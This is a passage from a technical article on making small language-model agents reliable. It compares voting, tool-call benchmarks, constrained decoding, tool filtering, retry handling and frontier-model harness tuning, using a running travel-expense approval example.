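The same one-step method is less reliable on some other puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé tried it on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With voting at k = 3, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side (143 moves) and 16% with 12 (168 moves). The model made almost no errors on most steps, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, where more votes only confirmed the same wrong move. Success also varied erratically with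 puzzle size. GPT-5.2 with voting solved every run with 14 pieces a side, none with 15 and 96% with 16.

A good average can hide such a step. Suppose the model has a 99% success rate on each of nine receipts but only 10% on the tenth. The average is still about 90%, but one call per receipt gets the whole claim right only 9% of the time. Voting with k = 3 lowers that to about 0.1%, whereas it would raise it to 99% if the success rate were 90% on every receipt.

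Copies of one model share their weaknesses. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) traces shared errors to common training and to prompts that push every copy the same way. According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three voters whose errors have correlation ρ count as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, or 1.5 when ρ = 0.5. The correlation can also change from case to case, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a study of 174,384 model votes.

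A developer can test whether errors are independent by running the same 500 steps twice. If the model gets 10% wrong each time and the errors are independent, about five steps will be wrong in both runs. If 40 are wrong both times, voting will fix few of them. The developer should then look at those steps one by one, since a clearer instruction, a missing fact or a line of code may fix errors that voting can't. Rewording the prompt for each vote may also help, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, if the exact wording causes the error.

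Different models can also vote together. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps were largely different for each model, so one model may be reliable where another always fails. Their own method uses a single model that looks ahead. When its first replies disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before. A bad move often leads to an impossible position a few moves later, and the model may then correct itself. With this method, o4-mini solved 100%, 56% and 76% of runs with 11, 12 and 13 pieces a side. The method misses an error when the first replies all agree on the same wrong move, because it then accepts the step at once. Pushkin and Abbé tested only models far larger than 3 billion parameters.

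### Steps that nobody has written down

In the million-move run, people supplied the strategy, defined what counts as a step and chose what information each model call received. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and they distinguish execution, which MAKER tests, from the insight needed to find a strategy. A short program can solve Towers of Hanoi perfectly, but they argue that the puzzle is still a useful test because its length is easy to change and the right move at each step is known.

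The objection is still a good guide for a deployed system. A program should do any step it can. If it can't do a step but can check it, checking is better than voting because a check doesn't depend on how often the model is right. A rule against illegal moves would have rejected the attempt to put disk 13 on disk 2 without waiting for 18 votes. Voting is most useful for steps that a program can neither do nor check, such as deciding whether "airport lounge" is a travel cost, provided the model usually gets them right.

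Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting the model find the steps itself. Copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two smaller problems, other copies voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to five levels deep. With enough votes, the system solved every product of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six digits. The result is promising, but multiplication has a right answer at every level and a limited number of sensible ways to split it. It is less clear whether a small model could split up an unfamiliar office task, because a poor split can leave out something that matters, and voting on the remaining steps would not reveal the omission.

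The hotel bill with two extra nights is an example. A developer might split the check of the travel form into ten steps, such as adding up the items, leaving out the fees, comparing the sum with the limit and looking for a signature. Voting could make each step almost perfectly reliable, but the system would still approve the extra nights, because no step compares the hotel dates with the conference dates.

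## Making tool calls reliable

Suppose the developer adds the missing step by telling the assistant to compare the hotel dates with the conference dates. The conference dates aren't on form 217, so the model has to fetch them from the company calendar with a tool call. If it requests the wrong event, or writes the request in a format the calendar program doesn't accept, voting on the comparison won't help.

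### Six decisions in one call

A tool call involves six decisions. The model decides whether it needs a tool, which tool to use, which values to give it (the arguments) and how to write the call. Once the result comes back, the model decides what to do with it and when to stop.

How well a model judges whether to call a tool seems to depend more on its training than on its size. MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools, includes requests that none of the tools fits. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B recognised these requests 43.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B, which is almost the same size, recognised them 83.6% of the time, close to the 84.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model of 2025.

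Choosing the right tool is harder when there are many. On RoTBench, which has 568 tools, Qwen2.5-3B picked the right tool in 12.4% of cases, Llama-3.2-3B in 56.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83.3%. Small models often invent a plausible tool name, such as "fetch_form" instead of "get_form".

Getting the arguments right is harder still. On RoTBench, Llama-3.2-3B scored 20.0% for arguments and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.6%. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), every model's most common error was using a value it had not yet obtained, which accounted for over 66% of failures. For example, the travel assistant might make up an event number instead of looking it up. A harness can catch many such errors by checking that every identifier in a call appears in the request or in an earlier result.

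The smallest and oldest models often fail to produce the required format. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested five models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 100 requests that named the tool and listed every value, so the models only had to write these out as JSON, a text format of labelled fields that programs can read. With a parser that extracted the JSON from any surrounding text, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 75% right when it always chose the most likely token. Three of the other models never got above 7%. Across all the runs, 588 of the 658 failures were replies with no recoverable JSON, and 3 were wrong values. Only 5 of 1,000 replies could be read without this extraction step. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have more training in tool use.

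Models can also misuse a tool's result. *ToolFailBench* (2026) includes tasks in which a tool returns a value that contradicts what models probably learned in training, so a model that repeats the familiar value has ignored the tool. The best of 19 models used its tools properly 86.33% of the time.

The opposite danger is that a model trusts a bad result. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) tested models on finding the functions that a code change would affect. Tools that describe the code's structure raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 11.4% to 21.4%, still below the 28.9% that a 32-billion-parameter model reached with plain text search. When random results replaced the tools' output, Qwen3-1.7B scored 2 points lower than it had with plain text search, and Gemma 4 E2B scored 4.4 points lower.

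Finally, a model can stop too early or too late. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) turned off the chain of thought for untrained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters because they often used up their output limit before taking any action.

### Scores on single calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a common test of single calls. A program compares the structure of the model's call with the expected one, without running the call. The simple category offers one tool, the multiple category offers several, and the parallel categories require several calls at once.

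FunctionGemma, which Google released in December 2025, is a narrowly trained model with 270 million parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma model card*, it scored 61.6% on simple BFCL calls and 29.5% when it had to make several calls with several tools available. On requests contributed by users, it scored 36.2% and 20.8% in the same two categories. It correctly made no call in 73.7% of cases where no tool fitted.

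Google intends developers to train FunctionGemma further on their own tools. Training it on Mobile Actions, a dataset of phone commands such as turning on the flashlight, raised its score on those commands from 58% to 85%, which still leaves about one in seven wrong. Ji (2026) describes in *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* how to train it to choose between similar tools. The gains from such training may not carry over to other tools, as *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) warns for a 350-million-parameter model trained for one benchmark, ToolBench.

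Newer general-purpose small models can do well on whole support conversations, as MiniCPM5-2B did on τ²-Bench Telecom. That result can't be compared directly with FunctionGemma's on BFCL because the two tests differ too much.

A developer should also read some of the raw calls, because automatic scores can be misleading. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes two cybersecurity models with nearly identical scores for tool use, even though the 0.7-billion-parameter model wrote working calls and the 1.1-billion-parameter model had never written one.

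### Chains of calls

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, measured how far small models get as tasks need more calls. They wrote 30 tasks on six levels and tested 16 open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, beside GPT-5. The study has 16,542 scored runs. All tasks share eight simulated tools, such as looking up a record or comparing two, and a small fixed database. The levels add one difficulty at a time:

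- No tools: follow instructions about a text.
- One tool: make a single call.
- Chain: use the result of one call in a second.
- Branching: choose the next step according to a result.
- Several sources: combine results and recover from conflicts between them.
- Long planning: keep to fixed constraints over many calls.

The model may take 1 step on the first level and up to 10 on the last. A run passes only if the answer is right, the model made the required calls, and it did nothing forbidden, such as inventing a tool or repeating an identical call. These are the pass rates for the models of 3 billion parameters or fewer:

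| Model | Parameters | No tools | One tool | Chain | Branching | Several sources | Long planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGemma | 0.27B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 80% | 44% | 39% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 76% | 69% | 40% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 44% | 68% | 80% | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| Granite 4 3B | 3B | 84% | 80% | 56% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
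| Ministral 3 3B | 3B | 72% | 88% | 56% | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | not published | 80% | 98% | 82% | 51% | 42% | 10% |

Qwen3.5-2B nearly matches GPT-5 on two-tool chains but scores 40% on branching and zero on long planning, where GPT-5 reaches only 10%. More parameters do not solve long planning: Gemma 4 26B, the best open model overall, ties with GPT-5 at about 60% across all 30 tasks but also scores zero on long planning.

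The scores are less precise than the number of runs suggests. Each small-model score comes from 125 runs, made up of five tasks in five wordings, each repeated five times at a setting that removes nearly all randomness. The runs therefore cover only about 25 different prompts, and most scores are multiples of 4%, as they would be if the repeats almost always agreed. Qwen3.5-2B's 40% on branching could mean that it solves two tasks in every wording and never solves the other three. Karmakar and Chatterjee give an interval of 73% to 86% for the model's score on chains, which is too narrow to apply to tasks outside the test.

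They also tried four changes that leave the weights unchanged. Telling the model that it "MUST call submit_decision" raised Ministral 3 8B from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5 on one long-planning task. The model had already been making the right calls, but wrote its answer as ordinary text instead of submitting it. The same instruction did not help Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, which all failed before reaching the submission step.

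Doubling the step limit raised GPT-5's successes on the same task from 1 in 9 runs to 4, but helped on almost no other task. Turning off chain of thought on two-tool chains raised Qwen3-32B's score by 12 points but lowered the scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions by 9 and 12 points, respectively.

A prompt telling the model to plan first, then act, then submit lowered the scores of all four models tested by 5 to 33 points. Ministral 3 8B lost the most. It followed the instruction not to call tools while planning, then wrote an answer without calling any.

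Fixes don't transfer between models because different models fail for different reasons. On long planning tasks, GPT-5 mostly gave up early or planned without acting, while Gemma 4 26B ran out of steps or invented tools. The smallest model in any of these four experiments had 4 billion parameters, so a developer using a smaller model would need to read its failed runs before choosing a fix.

AgentFloor is also limited by having only five tasks per level and simulated tools. All nine of GPT-5's failures on the first level came from one summary task, where its wording didn't match the keywords that the checker expected, so Granite's lead there means little. The test also counts only native tool calls, which a model writes in the special format that its software recognises. A correct call written as ordinary text counts as no call. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that a format mismatch caused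 Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, to fall from 93% on single calls to 16% on chains.

GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model either. Claude Opus 4.5 was well ahead of even GPT-5.2 on LOCA-bench's office tasks with short histories, so small models are probably further behind on multi-step work than the table suggests. The newest models still fail on some multi-step tasks, such as the "divert" tasks in DMAIC-Bench.

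### Forcing a valid format

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing a badly formatted call. The developer writes a schema, which lists the fields a call must have and the values each may take. Software turns the schema into rules for which tokens may come next at each point in the output. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as usual, and the software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero before picking the next one. This repeats until the call is complete.

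Suppose the schema allows three tools, "get_form", "search_policy" and "record_approval", and requires a whole number:

| Output so far | What may come next | What the software blocks |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{` | "Sure, here is the call" |
| `{"tool": "` | the start of one of the three names | "fetch_form" |
| `{"tool": "get_form", "number": ` | a digit | a number in quotation marks |
| `{"tool": "get_form", "number": 217` | another digit or `}` | any other text |

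The result is always valid JSON that names an existing tool and includes a number. The software would also accept a call to "record_approval" with the number 712.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of replies fitted the schema, depending on the model, and with constraints all of them did. Content accuracy also rose, from 77.1% to 98.6% for Llama-3.2-1B constrained by XGrammar, which slowed generation by less than 4%. The constrained 1B model beat the unconstrained Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 77.7%, but the 3B model reached 99.1% with the same constraint. Each of the 14 tasks is worth 7 points, so small differences mean little.

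The constraint did not make the model add a call it had left out. On a task that needed a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without the constraint, and the schema allowed this. Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email was just the numbers 1 to 5.

Constrained decoding can make the content of tool calls worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B write 200 calendar calls. When only the prompt asked for JSON, 91.5% of the calls were correct, compared with 48.0% under constrained decoding, though every call was valid in both cases. In 102 of the 104 failures under constrained decoding, the only error was the meeting's length, for example 180 minutes instead of 30. Because the errors are so concentrated in one field, they may come from a quirk of this model and schema, so the 43.5-point drop is a poor estimate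 of the usual loss.

Ray's other tests suggest a more general problem, that forcing the output format can lower a model's scores. On two-step arithmetic, three models under 2 billion parameters averaged 32.2% when the prompt asked for JSON and 5.3% when the software forced them to write only the answer. Two-thirds of the unforced replies broke the format, probably because the models wrote out their working first. Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, also fell, from 39.0% to 23.7% over five kinds of puzzle. SmolLM2-1.7B improved instead, because its unconstrained JSON was so poor.

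Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem in free text and constraining only the final tool call. In a small test on four models, answers produced this way were correct 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% when the constraint applied from the start and 31.5% with a prompt alone.

A schema does not make calls more correct if the model already writes valid ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a schema changed the BFCL accuracy of Llama and Mistral models by 0.0 points. In *STAGE* (2026), a schema improved the format of Qwen3-4B's output but not the values, while further training raised the accuracy of the values by 22 points.

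### Fewer tools, with familiar names

Each tool's description takes up space in the input. Forty tools at 100 tokens each would fill the roughly 4,000 tokens that are realistic on a phone. Long lists also make it harder for the model to choose the right tool. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), the untrained Qwen3-4B scored about 0.39 out of 1 on choosing tools when each search returned 5, 10 or 20 of them, and 0.19 when it returned 40.

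A harness can filter the list of tools before the model sees it. The simplest filters compare the request with the tool descriptions, as a document search does. *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (Patel, Belli and colleagues, 2025) also uses the calls the model has already made. It trains a small classifier on example tasks to predict the next tool, and shows Qwen3-0.6B only the most likely ones. On a set of everyday device tasks, the model chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 23.1% when a keyword search did the filtering and 30.7% with the best earlier method. On two more specialised sets it reached only about 27%. The classifier ranked the right tool at or near the top almost every time on the device tasks, so it did much of the choosing. If a filter like this drops the right tool, the model cannot call it.

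Filtering can also use plain rules. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) points out that a tool can be relevant to a request but premature. The travel assistant's harness could hide "record_approval" until the model has fetched both the form and the policy. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites a filtering method that also cut execution time by up to 70% on small devices.

Merging tools is another way to shorten the list. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models of 0.27 to 20.9 billion parameters on 81 tasks, offering the same functions as 8 to 10 narrow tools, four broader ones, two, or one. Four tools worked best, with task completion 16.4% higher than with the narrow tools and 33.6% higher than with a single tool. With a single tool, the model must specify the whole operation in the arguments, and in 28.2% of those runs it made no call.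 A 3.2-billion-parameter model with four tools did better than the 20.9-billion-parameter model with a badly matched set.

Part of the gain comes from making fewer calls per task. Putting a house into night mode, for example, took eight calls with the narrow tools and three with the four broader ones. If each call succeeds 95% of the time, a model completes eight calls in a row 66% of the time and three calls 86% of the time.

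Lee and colleagues changed only the tools' names. They gave the model a tool's description, asked it 32 times to suggest a name, and kept the suggestion with the most near-duplicates, on the theory that it was the most familiar from training. The harness translates the new names back before it runs a call. Renaming raised Llama-3.2-3B from 43.6% to 60.6% at recognising that no tool fits, and from 55.0% to 65.7% at choosing between similar tools. Names written by two human annotators gave 55.2% and 58.6%. Qwen2.5-3B gained less, from 12.4% to 18.1% on RoTBench's 568 tools, which is still far too low to use.

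### When a call fails

Most harnesses respond to a failed call by adding the call and its error message to the input and running the model again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the effect on six models of 0.14 to 1.7 billion parameters. The probability of writing the failed call, out of four possible calls, rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. About 83% of the effect came from the text of the failed call, which small models tend to copy. Clearer error messages, even with a hint about the right argument, made no measurable difference to repetition.

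Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 simulated office tasks, with several ways of handling a failure:

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Also has an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
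| Keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |
| Deletes the call and the error | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failure worked worst because it gave the model the same input that had produced the error. The model always chose its most likely token, so it usually wrote the same call again. Blocking repeats freed up steps, but the model did not use them to solve more tasks, and 18% of its actions were ordinary prose instead of tool calls. The instruction raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, but Gumaan could not identify why.

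A harness can often prevent a failed tool call by accepting one that is almost right. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) ran 39 open models in a database program they help develop. The program rejected 14,008 calls. In one case, a model supplied every required value but put a database command in the wrong field, wrote "reason" instead of "rationale" and sent a single piece of evidence where the program required a list. The program reported that three fields were missing, and the model sent the same faulty structure four times. Some errors were the program's own, such as telling models to remove a field from one tool but failing the run if they had not supplied that field to another.

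The developers changed the program to correct unambiguous slips in field names, accept a single item in place of a list, recognise calls written as ordinary text and stop giving the contradictory instruction. Granite 4.2 3B then succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, up from 21, which matched Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a hosted Google model from 2026. Five larger models improved too. The evidence is only moderately strong, because Bozoğlan and colleagues reran models that had scored low, and some of those would have improved by chance. Other small models still did poorly, with Qwen3.5-2B succeeding in 16 of 30 runs and Qwen3-1.7B in 12.

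The travel assistant's harness could safely convert the string "217" to a number, because only one reading is possible. It should not fill in a missing amount on an approval, because a plausible guess could authorise the wrong trip.

Some failures come from how the model is run, not from its tool calls. A 3-billion-parameter model in the same study ran out of time on all five runs of a planning task. The software running it had reserved memory for the model's full advertised context window. With the window capped at 32,768 tokens, the model passed all five.

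## Building and tuning the harness

The planning task with the memory problem failed five times out of five, and from the score alone, the 3-billion-parameter model would have seemed to be at fault. Developers who tune a harness therefore have to read failed runs, identify the cause, change one part of the harness and test the change on cases they did not use to design it.

### Reading failed runs

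A wrong final answer can come from many different mistakes. If the travel assistant approves form 217, it may have fetched the wrong form, misread the limit, forgotten the limit ten steps later or never looked for a signature. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, sort such mistakes into five kinds and match each with changes to the harness. For the travel assistant, the match might look like this:

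| Fault | What the log shows | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A call to "fetch_form", which doesn't exist | Fewer tools with familiar names |
| Missing knowledge | The model treats an ESTA as a conference fee | A line in the prompt that explains the term |
| Ignored instruction | An approval before the policy search, which the prompt forbids | Code that blocks early approvals |
| Long history | The same form fetched three times | Shorter tool results and a list of finished steps |
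| Planning | The model adds up the items and stops | A fixed list of steps |

Running each form several times helps the developer locate faults. If the model passes a form on one run and fails it on another, the developer can compare the two logs and find the step where they diverge. Faults are worth fixing when they turn up on many forms, since one that turns up only once may be chance.

In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) had a frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, do this reading and tune harnesses for agents that repair security flaws in software. Opus noticed that Gemma 4 31B wrote down its reasoning only in comments inside its commands. Runs with at least two early blocks of comments fixed the flaw 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the rest, but the model may just have commented more on easy flaws. Opus required a comment before every command and told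 the model to state the cause and the fix within about 15 commands. Success on separate test tasks rose by 32.5 points, so the comments probably did help.

Two models from the same family can need opposite fixes. In the basic harness, Gemma 4 31B got stuck in loops in 37% of its runs. Gemma 4 E4B, with about 4 billion effective parameters, usually stopped too early, after a median of 16 steps. A program that interrupts repeated commands helped the larger model but made no measurable difference to the smaller one.

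### Testing a change

With 200 travel forms, the developer could follow Yang and colleagues' split and use 40 for examining failures, 40 for choosing between versions of the harness and 120 for a single final test. The forms used for choosing must be separate from the test forms because the best-scoring version may owe part of its score to luck. If ten versions each have a true pass rate of 80% and independent errors, the best score among them on 40 forms will be nearly 90% on average. Testing the chosen version on the 120 unused forms removes this inflation.

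Lbath and colleagues also reran the winning version and the old one from scratch before accepting a change. They rejected 17 of the 22 rounds of proposed changes for the two Gemma models. Some changes that looked sensible lowered the success rate by more than 30 points.

A higher score does not show that a newly added part works. In one round, a set of changes that included a new testing tool raised Gemma 4 E4B's success rate by 15 points, even though the tool failed in 590 of its 611 calls. The researchers' automatic checks rejected the whole set. Opus repaired the tool, and the next version gained 28 points. The developer should therefore read some successful runs too.

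Changing one part at a time shows which change helped, but some parts only work together. When Lbath and colleagues removed parts of the finished E4B harness one by one, the losses added up to far more than the harness's total gain of 36 points. For example, an instruction to keep working until the repair passes a test is of little use if the model can't edit the file reliably. Two changes that each do nothing alone are worth trying together before dropping both.

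### When the model checks its own work

Many harnesses ask the model to check its own output and try again if it finds a fault. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Size*, tested a loop of this kind on models small enough for a laptop. The model first writes a plan, then carries it out, then judges the result. If the judgement is negative or the model runs out of time, the harness tries again up to twice, with a description of the problem. Cho compared this loop with the bare model and with a prompt that merely marked where the task began and where the output should go. These are the tasks solved out of 21:

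| Model | Bare model | Marked prompt | Four-step loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B (2.3B effective, 5.1B in total) | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 17 | 16 |

Self-checking explains little of Gemma's gain. Gemma passed four extra tasks with the harness. In three of them, the bare model had run out of time and the harness ran the task again. The bare model got no second try, so a plain retry might have worked as well. In the fourth, the self-checking loop removed a forbidden word. The one task that still failed asked for a report of at most 500 characters. Gemma wrote 542, miscounted them and approved its own report, though one line of code could have counted them correctly.

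On the full set of 24 tasks, including three web searches, Qwen produced five faulty outputs and approved all five when it checked its own work. Cho attributes the drop from 20 to 18 to the checking loop, but the harness never retried these five tasks, so the planning step or chance is a more likely cause. The harness did send all seven of Llama's faulty outputs back for another try, but none came out fully correct.

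Cho ran each task once and was the only person to score the answers. If the loop made no difference, a result as lopsided as Gemma's (four tasks gained, none lost) would still occur one time in eight. Qwen's loss of two tasks is even weaker evidence. The Llama runs also took place in separate sessions with different loads on the computer. For these reasons, the study's individual failures are more useful than its totals.

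Studies with more data support the suspicion that models judge their own work poorly. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models miss errors in their own output that they would correct if the same errors came from a user. According to *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), asking small models to criticise their own reasoning made it worse, while giving them retrieved documents improved it.

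More rounds of checking don't solve the problem. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models grew worse at recognising correct answers the longer those answers stayed in the correction loop. The paper also tries a method that hides the original answer. The model lists questions about the facts and calculations behind its answer, answers each one separately and then compares the answers. For a travel form, the harness could ask "What is the last night on the hotel bill?" and "When does the conference end?" in separate calls, then compare the dates in code.

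Whether a check is worth having depends on how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right ones it spoils. Suppose the assistant gets 80 of 100 forms right, and the checker flags 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. The assistant retries each flagged form, succeeding half the time where its first answer was wrong and four times in five where it was right. The retries then fix six forms and spoil one or two. If the checker catches only 2 of the 20 wrong answers, the retries fix one form and still spoil one or two, so they add computation without improving accuracy.

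The developer can measure this by giving the checker 50 right and 50 wrong answers and counting how many right ones it rejects and how many wrong ones it approves. Testing on the assistant's ordinary output would be misleading, because 80% of those answers are right, and a checker that approved everything would be correct 80% of the time.

In Lbath and colleagues' harness for Gemma 4 E4B, a tool checks the model's repair by rebuilding the software, running the input that used to crash it and reporting whether it still crashes. The instructions tell the model not to finish until the tool reports success. Without this tool, the model in one case reran the crash test four times without rebuilding the software, so it tested the old version each time. With the full harness, Gemma 4 E4B's success rate on SEC-bench, a set of 200 real flaws, rose from 4.8% to 40.8%.

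### How many instructions a small model can take

A developer who reads a few failures may want to add a rule for each one, which lengthens the prompt. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested how longer instructions affect small models, using three prompts on 24 tasks that involved reading and editing files. The light prompt gave a role and the task in two lines. The balanced prompt added a four-step procedure and a list of the files the model could change. The strict prompt had six stages, success criteria and instructions for checking the result.

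| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0% | 58% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% | 4% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (size not published) | 96% | 58% | 67% |

Qwen changed a file it should have left alone in 15 of the 24 tasks under each of the light and strict prompts, and in 7 under the balanced prompt. Cho's explanation is that the balanced prompt gave the model just enough guidance and the strict one gave it more than it could follow.

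The jump from no tasks to 14 and back to 1 is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. Cho wrote only one prompt of each kind and ran each task once, so the result may depend on the wording. The 95% interval for the 58% success rate runs from 37% to 78%. The small models also had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, and every prompt contained all twelve files in the workspace. Longer instructions left less room for the answer, which may explain some of Qwen's failures.

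Gemma's steady 92% shows that long instructions don't harm every model of this size, but AgentFloor's plan-first prompt lowered the scores of all four models tested. A developer should therefore try a short, a medium and a long prompt on the comparison forms. Moving rules from the prompt into code, where possible, also leaves the model fewer instructions to follow.

### Letting a frontier model rewrite the harness

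Reading logs and testing changes takes time, and the work must be repeated for each new model. Yang and colleagues automated it for seven business tasks: auditing attendance and payroll records, approving budgets, sending stock alerts, finding anomalies in sensor data, writing browser tests, administering a shopping site and restructuring code. They used three models that are small only under a broad definition. Gemma 4 26B has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active per token, and Qwen3-Coder has 30 billion, with about 3 billion active. Ministral 3 8B uses all 8 billion of its parameters for every token.

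Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model of early 2026, did the tuning. The program kept a pool of harnesses and repeated the following cycle:

1. It picks a harness from the pool and runs the smaller model with it on a few training cases.
2. Gemini reads the complete logs, the harness code and notes on earlier attempts, and edits the prompt, the tools or the checks.
3. A quick test catches broken code, which Gemini then repairs.
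4. The program runs the new version on the same cases. If the score improves, it runs the version on the validation cases and adds it to the pool if it beats earlier versions there.

Each search had a budget of $20, including the cost of running the smaller model. Yang and colleagues ran three searches for every pair of task and model and kept the harness with the best validation score, so each pair cost about $60. They then ran the chosen harness three times on the test cases, which numbered 60 for most tasks. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same test cases in the original general-purpose harness.

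| Model | Original harness | Tuned harness | Recovery | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4% | 80.2% | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 26.9% | 74.8% | 83% | 76% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | – | – | – |

(The paper's abstract gives the best recovery as 89.7%, which is Gemini's own score. The ratio of 80.2 to 89.7 is 89.4%.)

Tuning brought a significant improvement in 16 of the 21 pairs, and seven of them caught up with Gemini. Gemma did so at about 4% of Gemini's price per case. The averages conceal very different results by task:

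| Task | Gemma 4 26B, original → tuned | Ministral 3 8B, original → tuned | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance audit | 91.7 → 95.7 | 0.2 → 63.3 | 96.5 |
| Budget approval | 75.0 → 98.3 | 28.8 → 53.7 | 97.3 |
| Stock alerts | 5.0 → 58.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 86.7 |
| Sensor anomalies | 5.0 → 99.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 98.9 |
| Browser tests | 9.9 → 98.1 | 0.4 → 22.3 | 85.7 |
| Shopping site | 1.1 → 45.6 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 76.7 |
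| Code restructuring | 32.2 → 65.0 | 31.7 → 30.0 | 86.1 |

Gemma beat Gemini on three tasks, though Gemini might also have gained from a tuned harness. Ministral still scored zero on two.

The travel assistant needs a harness closely resembling the one tuned for budget approval. In the budget-approval task, the agent has to collect equipment requests, look up prices, tell each manager the total cost and bring every department within its budget and emergency reserve. The original harness gave the model a short prompt and a large set of tools, and left it to work out a procedure. After 23 rounds, Gemini had made three main changes. The prompt now listed the steps in order, the harness hid the tools that the job didn't need, and a short program blocked any message identical to one already sent to the same person. When a message was blocked, the model received an error message with instructions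 to move on to the next step or finish. Gemma's average time per case fell from 77 to 33 seconds, and its cost fell by more than half.

For the sensor task, Gemini wrote a database tool that returned shorter results, cut more than 40 tools to seven and put the rule for naming tables in the prompt. Gemma's score rose from 5.0% to 99.4%. A jump that large suggests the model could already do the analysis but the original harness had kept it from reaching the data.

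Yang and colleagues got worse harnesses when a cheaper model did the rewriting, and better ones when the rewriter saw the raw logs instead of summaries. Lbath and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B's success rate rose by 32.2 points when Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote its harness, but by only 6.5 when Gemma did the rewriting itself. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, however, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that updates written by Qwen3.5-9B helped about as much as those by Claude Opus 4.6. But their rewriters could change only written guidance, such as prompts and stored procedures, and not the tools. Since a rewrite costs tens of dollars, a developer has little reason to use a weak model for it.

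Copying a harness from another model is less promising. *AutoSaddler* (2026) moved harnesses tuned on Claude Opus 4.6 unchanged to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. One method kept a gain of 5.6 points, and two others kept 1.4 and 0.2. Lbath and colleagues likewise found that each model gained most from a harness built for it.

### Why varied tasks did worse

A harness stores a solution once and reuses it. This works when every case follows the same path, as in an attendance audit, where the agent gathers the records, processes them and writes a summary. In code restructuring, projects are organised differently and requests vary, so a step that helps with one case may mislead the model on the next. Covering more cases also makes the prompt longer, which is a problem for some small models.

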